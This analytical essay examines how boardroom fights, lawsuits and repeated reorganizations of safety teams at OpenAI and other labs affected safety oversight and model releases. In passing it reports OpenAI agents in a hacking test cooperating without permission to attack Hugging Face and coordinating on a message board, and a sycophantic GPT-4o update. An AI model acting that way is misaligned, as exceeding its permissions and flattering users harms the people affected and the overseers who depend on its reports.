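Directors who never quarrel with a chief executive may not be overseeing the company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important duties. Asked to assume that Altman had skipped a safety review and lied about it, he said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000 by then, but his view of a board's duties is fairly conventional.

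On this reading, the months that OpenAI's directors spent on Altman were a form of safety deliberation, because everything else they did relied on his reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model has been through its safety review. The chief executive says that it has. An honest one would say so only if it were true, and a dishonest one would say so regardless. If the director cannot tell which kind of chief executive this is and gives each an even chance, the probability of a completed review is

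0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.89

If the director knew that the chief executive was honest, the director's confidence in what the executive said would be 100%. If the director knew that the executive was dishonest, it would remain at 80%, and the hour spent listening would have achieved nothing. Working out whom to believe could therefore be the best use of a board's limited time.

Statements about the firing at the time count against this argument. In a memo quoted by Fortune, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap denied that the decision had to do with OpenAI's safety practices. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale found that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. Toner herself wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow the company down and were concerned with their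 ability to "effectively supervise the company" (Fortune, 2023).

These statements are compatible with the argument, because a board can lose confidence in the reports it gets without knowing of any particular dangerous model. WilmerHale's finding rules out a specific alarm about a product, but a breakdown of trust between a board and its chief executive is still a safety problem if the board relies mainly on him for information about safety.

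The better objection is that the directors did their job badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They also expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied on Murati for claims about other executives and had not checked them with Lightcap, Kwon or Brockman. He told OpenAI's lawyer that it "didn't occur to" him to check with Brockman.

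Secrecy is a better excuse for skipping these checks than lack of time, since the board had been worrying for months. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Checking a story with five executives would have risked warning him. The directors deliberated for a long time among very few people, then acted before they could explain themselves to anyone else. Murati supported Altman's return partly because, as she testified, the board had not followed a process that people could trust.

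The fight might still have benefited OpenAI, as trouble elsewhere sometimes benefits busy directors, if those who learned the most from it had stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had learned exactly where OpenAI's safety reporting was weak, but all three left the board within days. OpenAI went through a year of scrutiny and kept perhaps a quarter of what its directors had learned, because only D'Angelo stayed.

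There is also some evidence that the conflict slowed capability work before the firing. Drawing on Hagey's account, Mowshowitz writes that Altman had promised both Sutskever and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could set the direction of research, and that this cost the company months of productivity. The dispute was over who controlled research, and nobody used the lost months for safety. Murati testified that after Altman came back, he was still slow to make decisions and avoided some controversial questions altogether. She described this as an old habit, so the crisis may have had little to do with it.

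### What a trial can establish

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to stop OpenAI's restructuring during the case, but offered an early trial of the main claims. The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*.

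On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The case ended before the jurors could consider whether his accusations were true (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). No court has decided which witnesses were right about Altman's honesty or the safety reviews.

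Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Musk owned a competing AI company. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their jobs (Ruwitch, 2026). Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats. Murati now runs a rival lab, and Sutskever had a stake in OpenAI whose value his lawyer told him not to reveal. Shivon Zilis, a former director, has children with Musk. She testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about not hearing of ChatGPT in advance.

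These people's admissions against their own interest are more convincing than their statements in their own defence. Sutskever conceded that he had only thought he knew Altman's position on the GPT-4 Turbo review, and that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". His concession is credible because it weakens his own memo. Murati's claim that Altman misled her is harder to assess. She was under oath, and Kwon could contradict her, but she also had an old grievance against Altman.

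The trial was a poor source of evidence on management attention. The judge told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, so they concentrated on promises, money and honesty. The court had unsealed only parts of the main depositions before the trial (TechYes, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer came closest to raising the question of directors' time by asking Sutskever how often Toner and McCauley came to the office. Sutskever's lawyer objected that "how engaged they were as board members" was irrelevant. Sutskever said that McCauley came about as often as there were board meetings, but that he could not remember when those were.

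WilmerHale could have settled more of this, since it read the documents without having to prove a legal claim. But the New Yorker found that the firm never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. Taylor and Summers commissioned the review, which would support or undermine their own choice of chief executive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board read about as many documents on the Texas City explosion and published its evidence in full.

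The lawsuit must also have taken up some of Altman's and Brockman's time. Both gave depositions in 2025 and spent part of the spring of 2026 fighting for their jobs in court. Brockman's time mattered most for the Hugging Face breach because he took part in daily security decisions. But the trial ended about eight days before anyone first saw the agents' message board, so it was not taking up his time when that warning should have reached top management. At most, he may have been catching up on other work.

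### The fight over OpenAI's structure

The old board could fire Altman because OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its business. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public purpose. The Elysian describes an open letter of April 2025 that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The signatories included former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed a revised conversion on 28 October 2025.

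OpenAI has not published how many hours its executives spent on the restructuring. Lawyers could draft most of the documents, but Altman, Taylor and a few others had to agree terms with two attorneys general, Microsoft and investors. They also faced a deadline, since the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. By March and Simon's reasoning, safety questions without a deadline would probably have received less attention. This is only a prediction, and no safety review is known to have suffered. The restructuring didn't stop capability work either, as OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

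The dispute led to some safety provisions. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, Kolter, as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI is unlikely to have offered all this unprompted, since its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

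Officials with legal power pressed OpenAI for specific terms over several months, and the terms became binding. This is the best example in OpenAI's history of friction that improved the formal position of safety. In November 2023, the directors had the power to dismiss Altman but no list of changes they wanted from him. In the end he kept his job, and they gained no new authority over safety reviews. Still, Kolter's right to attend company board meetings will help only if he has time to go and somebody puts safety on the agenda.

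### DeepMind's bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold their London lab to Google in 2014, they worried about who would control very powerful AI and made an ethics board a condition of the sale. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was nonprofit status, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarizes a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Parmy Olson. Olson's 2024 book *Supremacy* describes a plan for a "global interest company", with duties to the public as well as to its owner. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

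Neither company has disclosed how much of its leaders' time the talks took, but a rough comparison with OpenAI is possible. If three DeepMind leaders had each spent six hours a week on the talks for 48 weeks a year over six years, they would have used about 5,200 hours. If ten people at OpenAI had worked only on the November crisis for five 16-hour days, they would have used 800. DeepMind's slower dispute could easily have taken more than six times as many hours without ever keeping anyone from doing their job.

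The talks over control apparently displaced little of DeepMind's research. During those years, its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes about as accurately as many laboratory experiments. DeepMind's safety researchers also published steadily. Under the queue model, either the talks took a small share of the leaders' time or the leaders had time to spare. DeepMind might have achieved even more without the distraction, but nobody can test that.

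It is hard to call the time spent on the talks wasted, because DeepMind's leaders were arguing about one of the most basic safety questions, who should decide what to do with a dangerous AI system. Google can reasonably reply that it was paying for the lab's large losses and was entitled to control it. The priorities explanation fits this case well, because both sides had six years to think and still wanted different things.

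OpenAI's experience suggests that DeepMind might have gained less from independence than its founders hoped. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but when it did so, opposition from employees and Microsoft forced it to reverse the decision within a week. An independent DeepMind would have had a similar weakness if it still depended on Google for money and computing power.

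Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and Google did not appoint a successor with the same title. A Google spokesperson said he was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". An employee in London who used to take safety concerns to Hassabis may now have to persuade someone in California. If Google had agreed to an independent board in 2021, that board would still have been in place after Hassabis changed jobs.

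## Reorganizations of safety teams

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI changed who ran some part of its safety work about once every three months, while fights over who controls a frontier lab are rare. A reorganization usually takes less of a chief executive's time than such a fight, but it can do more lasting harm if it closes the channels through which warnings reach top executives.

| Date | Change | In charge before | In charge afterwards |
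|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Leike | John Schulman, a co-founder, with staff spread across research |
| July 2024 | Preparedness changes heads | Aleksander Mądry | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Miles Brundage | The chief economist, Mission Alignment and other teams |
| March 2025 | Preparedness loses its head | Candela | Several teams, with Sandhini Agarwal over governance |
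| February 2026 | Preparedness gets a head again | Nobody | Dylan Scandinaro |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Achiam, who had reported to Altman | The managers of other teams |
| March 2026 | Altman gives up direct oversight of safety and security | Altman | Executives below him |
| July 2026 | Safety moves under research | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems | Saachi Jain, reporting to Mia Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen |
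| Late July 2026 | Preparedness loses its head again | Scandinaro | Leaders for each subject, reporting to Jain |

Some of these reorganizations come with growth, because a company that expands quickly usually has to change its structure. OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to roughly 4,500 in March 2026, according to an organization chart by the technology news site The Information.

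### Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, but he did not complain that anyone was too busy to listen.

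Schulman took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic that August. By then, the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work) had shrunk from about 30 people to 16, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher quoted in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*. This is one person's estimate, and it depends on who counts as AGI safety staff, but losses near that size would matter more than the new reporting lines.

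Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready, and that he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the other members across the company. Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Achiam was building.

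OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment too, after 16 months. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Any project that Mission Alignment had taken over from AGI Readiness therefore needed its third owner in less than a year and a half.

OpenAI's mission alignment team had only seven people, and it is not obvious that any test or launch depended on them. Platformer describes their job as promoting OpenAI's mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's more ambitious description of the job, which was to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Achiam's direct reporting line to Altman may have mattered more than the team's work. When OpenAI announced the team in September 2024, Altman listed Achiam among the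 six people who would report to him.

### Three heads of Preparedness in three years

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023, with Mądry, an MIT professor, in charge.

| Head of Preparedness | From | To | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Late October 2023 | July 2024 | About 9 months |
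| Candela | July 2024 | Late March 2025 | About 8 months |
| Vacant | Late March 2025 | Early February 2026 | About 10 months |
| Scandinaro | Early February 2026 | Late July 2026 | Between 5 and 6 months |

The three heads served an average of about seven and a half months, and the post was empty for nearly a third of the time. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of about nine general-purpose models a year, a typical head would have seen five or six launches. If a head needed two launches to learn how the company makes its decisions, they would have had three or four more in which to improve them.

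All three stayed at OpenAI when they left the post, so a successor could still ask them questions. OpenAI told staff that Mądry was getting a "bigger role within the research organization", but someone who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee saw his removal as a serious loss and told the newsletter Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Candela went back to writing code on a healthcare team and called himself an intern.

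The ten-month vacancy is harder to excuse by a shortage of any resource. Altman advertised the job publicly in late December 2025, nine months after Candela left it, at a salary of $555,000. OpenAI could have afforded to start looking in April. More likely, it thought it could do without a head of preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, and that OpenAI had put all governance of it under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal chaired.

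Under that arrangement, OpenAI still made an inconvenient safety decision while the post of head was vacant. It decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on its own, as its first model with High capability in biology, and applied the stronger safeguards this requires. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a head would have made the decision earlier or made others like it.

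### Altman gives up direct oversight

In March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", The Information reported. This is the clearest case on record of a lab's chief executive shifting his own time away from safety.

Altman's earlier statements make the change look sharper. In his September 2024 note announcing Mission Alignment, he wrote that he had spent most of the past year or so on the non-technical parts of the company and looked forward to focusing mostly on the technical and product parts. That year included the aftermath of his firing, and his remark is about as close as any executive has come to saying how much attention the firing took up. The following spring, OpenAI reshuffled its executives so that he could concentrate on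 research and products, according to *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team as Altman Refocuses on Tech*. In May 2025 he said that hiring Simo would free him for research, computing power and safety systems, but ten months later he handed safety over.

There is some support for both explanations here. Altman was evidently short of time, since he had to drop something, but he chose what to drop and kept fundraising. Dessein and colleagues' model predicts this kind of all-or-nothing choice.

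A more generous reading is that investors insist on seeing the chief executive, while a specialist can supervise safety research better than Altman can. Lo and colleagues found that busy managers sensibly concentrate on the work they know best, and Altman was an investor before he ran OpenAI. He was also making cuts elsewhere, and in the same announcement he wound down Sora, the company's video app, a decision that led Disney to abandon a planned $1 billion investment.

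Under Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates still makes the final decision on a release. If he kept that role, he was now approving the work of people he no longer supervised. How much this matters depends on details OpenAI has not disclosed, such as whether he still met regularly with the head of safety.

### Chen's memo and the case for integration

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Maxwell Zeff, who broke the story in WIRED, quotes a memo to staff from Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly", and that "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today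 than ever before".

Departing staff had been saying for two years that launches came too fast. Chen's memo is better evidence, because he ran the research that produced the models and had no grievance. He describes governance friction, in which more people had to agree on more things in shorter periods, but he does not say that executives lacked time.

He also takes the faster release cadence as given. OpenAI could have eased the problem by releasing fewer models, but it chose to change who reports to whom. In terms of the queue model, launch dates stay fixed and everything else is scheduled around them.

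His case for the change is reasonable. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site TNW, summarizes it as including safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, instead of using them as a final checkpoint. A team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can only approve it or object. If the same people help design the training, they may catch a fault while it is still easy to fix.

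OpenAI's history offers some support for integrating safety teams with the rest of the company. Closer contact between safety researchers and launch staff might have led the company to test for sycophancy before releasing its flattering GPT-4o update. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public mandate, but this independence did not secure the computing power it was promised, because the team had no authority over the people who controlled it.

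Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article on the change, argues that this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had picked a product manager instead of Glaese, who has a background in alignment, but she reports to Chen, who is responsible for getting models finished.

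The disagreement depends on whether integrated safety staff would hear of enough additional problems to make up for pressing a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate safety team hears of 60% of serious problems and presses 80% of those with someone who can stop a launch. Then 48% of serious problems get proper consideration. Safety staff who sit among the researchers might hear of 90%. If they press only half of these, because their boss also wants the launch, the share falls to 45%, and OpenAI is slightly worse off. If they press 60%, the share rises to 54%. Integration helps as long as they press more than about 53% of the problems they hear about.

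Nobody has measured how many objections safety staff at a lab raise or what becomes of them. Until a lab does, any estimate is a guess unsupported by data.

The July change also lengthened the route from the head of safety to the chief executive. When Altman oversaw safety directly, the head of safety could raise anything with him. Jain's concerns now pass through Glaese and Chen first. If the head of safety has ten matters a month that Altman should hear about, and each person in between passes on seven out of ten, about five would reach him. Simon would have approved of this filtering if the matters Glaese and Chen dropped were the least important ones.

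### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

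The two accounts differ less than they appear to. In both, senior people handle separate subjects and no one heads Preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that, as the site understood it, the only change to the team was Scandinaro's move out of the head role. He now studies the safety of self-improving AI. The accounts still disagree about whether three groups with a common boss are a team, but that matters less than whether anyone combines their findings.

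TNW's original article argued that no single team now had a complete view. According to OpenAI, Jain does, at least formally. Preparedness used to have someone whose whole job was catastrophic risk, but Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and OpenAI had named her only as interim head in July.

A single owner is most useful for dangers that don't fit within one team's subject. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a hacking test, but OpenAI was surprised that they cooperated without permission. That behaviour was relevant to the cybersecurity testers, the researchers who study models' behaviour and the staff who protect OpenAI's own systems. If five groups keep one another informed directly, they have ten relationships to maintain. With one coordinator they have five, though all the groups then depend on the coordinator keeping up.

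TNW also gave the counterargument that a central risk team can become the place where people file warnings and forget them. But BP's breakup of Amoco's central process safety group is a reason for caution about dispersing such a team. That breakup also put safety staff closer to the machinery, and it did not prevent the Texas City explosion.

TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether anyone in it would still have the standing to announce that a model had reached a critical threshold. A month later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached one. Much of Astra's testing presumably began under Scandinaro, so the next such model will be a better test of the new structure.

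### Executives competing for Altman's attention

Besides covering Preparedness, the Financial Times article of 15 August described a company that had reorganized repeatedly that year, where staff were tired and executives competed for Altman's attention.

Accounts of the article differ on the number of reorganizations. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026) and 环球网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼加紧筹备IPO之际* (2026) both give the newspaper's count as nearly six, while 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026) gives it as nearly five. An English phrase such as "nearly half a dozen" would explain both. Public events fit either number, since OpenAI made notable changes in February, March, April and August, and two in July. Most of these changes affected much more than the safety teams.

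The remark about Altman's attention came from a person familiar with the company's internal power struggles, who described intense politics among the executives. It is the most direct statement that a lab chief's attention is scarce enough to fight over. But it comes from a single anonymous source, and people who compete for a boss's attention often want the boss's support, for example in a budget dispute, more than the boss's time.

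Greg Brockman's workload is better evidence of a shortage of management attention. In March 2026, The Information's chart showed him spending most of his time writing code. He then took over the product teams while Simo was on medical leave, and added the company's sales strategy when she stepped down in July. *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* describes him as controlling daily operations in a way he never had before, while Altman worked on the planned share offering. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that he was meeting more customers and teams than ever.

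According to employees, the same man made many of the company's daily security decisions. Within about four months he went from programming to running much of a company with $40 billion in annualized revenue. If anyone at OpenAI had too little time for a security warning that summer, it was most likely him, because of the reorganizations. But no witness has said that a warning waited for him.

Two people told the Financial Times that staff were exhausted and frustrated by the constant changes and saw a share buyback as a way out. OpenAI had just bought nearly $7 billion of shares from its employees, some of whom received more than $10 million. The buyback makes it difficult to attribute later departures to the reorganizations, because employees who had just become rich could afford to leave for other reasons. Baron and colleagues found that start-ups suffered when upheaval drove out senior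 staff, and OpenAI was at risk of this whatever caused the departures.

OpenAI had little institutional memory to lose. Robinson wrote that his three and a half years there made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Headcount figures alone imply that at least five out of six employees in March 2026 had joined after the boardroom crisis.

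OpenAI told the newspaper that it moved at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to change its structure. Some investors agreed that reorganizing before a share offering was normal, and a source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of the sales executives, but it is a strange description of the safety staff. Whatever their merits as managers, four people with an overview of OpenAI's safety work left or changed jobs within a few weeks that summer. Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam left, and Scandinaro changed jobs. Agarwal had led the group that judged whether safeguards were good enough.

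The company's change of focus also hurt research. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) linked departures that winter to the focus on ChatGPT. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the paper that the company's advantage had shifted "from research to user behaviour". If OpenAI's leaders agree with her, safety and other research were losing priority to the product.

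### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google had made the same argument as Chen two years earlier. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from the research division into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. A few months before that, WIRED had reported that Google was splitting up Responsible Innovation, a team that checked new products against the company's AI principles, after the team's leader left.

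Gemini's embarrassing pictures of people appeared within weeks of that report. Google attributed the pictures to a tuning mistake, and nobody has shown that the old team would have caught it.

The Information reported that Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist was among those who had approved the guidelines. This seems to be the kind of mistake that critics of integrating safety teams into product groups fear, but review by a named person responsible for ethics did not prevent it.

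The best-known change at Anthropic is the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team and left in February 2026, according to Future Humanism (2026). Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Like Leike, he was describing priorities. But Anthropic has also kept a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties are set out in its policy. Those duties stayed the same when one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, handed the job to another, Jared Kaplan, in 2024. No policy secured the post of head of Preparedness at OpenAI in this way, so the company could leave it vacant without breaking a rule.

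All three companies that broke up a central safety team gave part of its work to the people who build models or products, so OpenAI's choice to do so was fairly ordinary. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams unusually often, but its staff talk to reporters more than most, and quieter reorganizations elsewhere may have gone unreported.

### Did safety work suffer?

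If reorganizations disrupt safety work, safety reports should be late or missing more often when Preparedness has no head. OpenAI's better-known cases do not follow that pattern:

| Release | Head of Preparedness | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Mądry | About three months late |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | Candela | About three weeks late |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | None |
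| GPT-5, August 2025 | None | On release day |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None | On release day |

Of these releases, only GPT-4.1 fits the theory. It came out three weeks after Candela left, and OpenAI said it needed no report because it was not a frontier model. The report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, was late while Candela was still in the job. Google was weeks late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro the same spring, though it had no comparable breakup of a safety team that month. Competition between the two companies explains these delays at least as well. Five releases chosen for being well known can't show whether the theory is right, and a report published on time may still be poor.

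There is better evidence that people lost track of who was responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that it was never clear, even from the inside, what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. Turnover among members of the first Safety and Security Committee may be part of the reason. OpenAI appointed five senior employees to the committee, alongside directors, in May 2024. By April 2025, only two of the five were still in the same or similar roles.

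OpenAI broke its most famous failed commitment, 20% of computing power for Superalignment, before any of these changes, so no reorganization caused the breach. But dissolving the team did remove the people with the best reason to keep asking for the computing power. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and dropped another commitment, to test versions of its models that had received extra training in dangerous subjects. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The revision came out weeks after Candela left the post, but a spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing it, so his absence is a poor explanation for the dropped commitment.

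Timing alone does not show that a reorganization caused a later event, and it is especially weak evidence at OpenAI because reorganizations were so frequent. About half of all days between mid-May 2024 and late September 2026 fell within two months after one of the nine in the record, so an unrelated bad event had about an even chance of looking like a consequence.

OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization, which moved safety under Glaese, cannot have caused the earlier lapses over the agents' message board, unless planning for it was already taking up people's time. Staff had first seen the board in May and had looked into it again in June. The reorganization is easy to blame because Heidecke's resignation and Chen's memo became public on about 10 July, the same week that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. Altman's withdrawal in March came early enough to have mattered. To find out whether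 it did, an investigator would need to know who received security warnings in his place and how many other jobs that person had by June.

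## Whether internal turmoil slows capability work

If turmoil slows work on stronger models, the delay could partly offset the harm to safety reviews. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 delayed the GPT Store, but the store was a product, so its delay doesn't show that work on stronger models slowed. The time between major models is a better measure of capability work.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. This table combines the index with the labs' own announcement dates for three upheavals:

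| Upheaval | Last interval before | Interval during or just after | Next interval | Scores of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's crisis, November 2023 | 237 days, GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 189 days, to GPT-4o | 122 days, to o1-preview | 125.8, none, 128.8, 135.9 |
| Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind, April 2023 | 401 days, PaLM to PaLM 2 | 210 days, to Gemini 1.0 | 71 days, to Gemini 1.5 | 114.6, none, 116.7, 127.1 |
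| Meta's reorganizations, 2025 | 256 days, Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | 368 days, to Muse Spark | 92 days, to Muse Spark 1.1 | 129.0, 133.0, 154.6, none |

PaLM 2 came out 20 days after Google's merger, so Google must have built it under the old structure. The Gemini scores are for the Pro versions.

OpenAI and Google released models at shorter intervals after their upheavals. Meta took almost four months longer than before to release a model, then released the next one within about three months.

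### Why the table can mislead

Labs plan and train major models many months ahead of release. GPT-4o came out 178 days after the board fired Altman, and OpenAI had probably started on it before then. If the crisis disrupted plans for the next big training run, the damage would have appeared a year or more later.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, may be a case of internal turmoil slowing capability work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 18 times as much computing power to train it as it had used for GPT-4. It scored 137.6, below the 142.7 of OpenAI's o1 from two months earlier. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) quotes Altman as telling TIME that in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, "we fell behind where we wanted to be". But he did not connect this to the turmoil of 2023, and too much else happened in between for anyone to test the link.

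The whole field was also speeding up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain; PaLM's true score could be anywhere from about 99 to 119. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks. Any lab would have felt pressure to release models more often, whatever was happening on its board.

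Shorter intervals can also hide slow progress. OpenAI gained only 3 points on the index in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, or about 2.5 a year, well below the trend at the time. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo has no score, so the index can't show whether the slow stretch came before or after the crisis.

The comparison also depends on which models count as major releases. Meta's interval between releases tripled from 120 days to 368 if Llama 3.3, a smaller model from December 2024, is included, but barely changed, from 352 days to 368, if only whole generations count.

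Three cases would prove little even if all three intervals changed in the same direction. If upheavals had no effect and each interval was as likely to lengthen as to shorten, that would still happen a quarter of the time.

### Meta fell behind before it reorganized

In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was 1 point behind the best model on the index. By April 2025 Llama 4 was 12 points behind, and Meta soon postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. The reorganizations came after this, starting in May, when Meta split its AI staff between products and foundation models. In June it invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta split the division into four groups in August and cut about 600 jobs there in October. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations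 to make a decision.

Despite that unusually disrupted year, Meta was only about 3 points behind the leader when it announced the division's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. It had gained 21.5 points in a year, while Epoch AI puts the trend for the best models since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Meta followed with version 1.1 in July (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*), version 1.3 around the start of September, and an open version with 816 billion parameters in October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*).

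Meta was also buying researchers and computing power on an enormous scale, and a lab that is catching up can copy techniques that others already know work. The scores therefore don't show how much the reorganizations slowed Meta's work. But they make it hard to argue that a year of upheaval must cripple capability work, at least in a company with that much money.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

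Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot, in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two of its creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to offer it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. By the end of 2022, only a small number of people outside the company could use it. Google's approval process included teams that checked whether products were fair and ethical, and a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, sat on the council.

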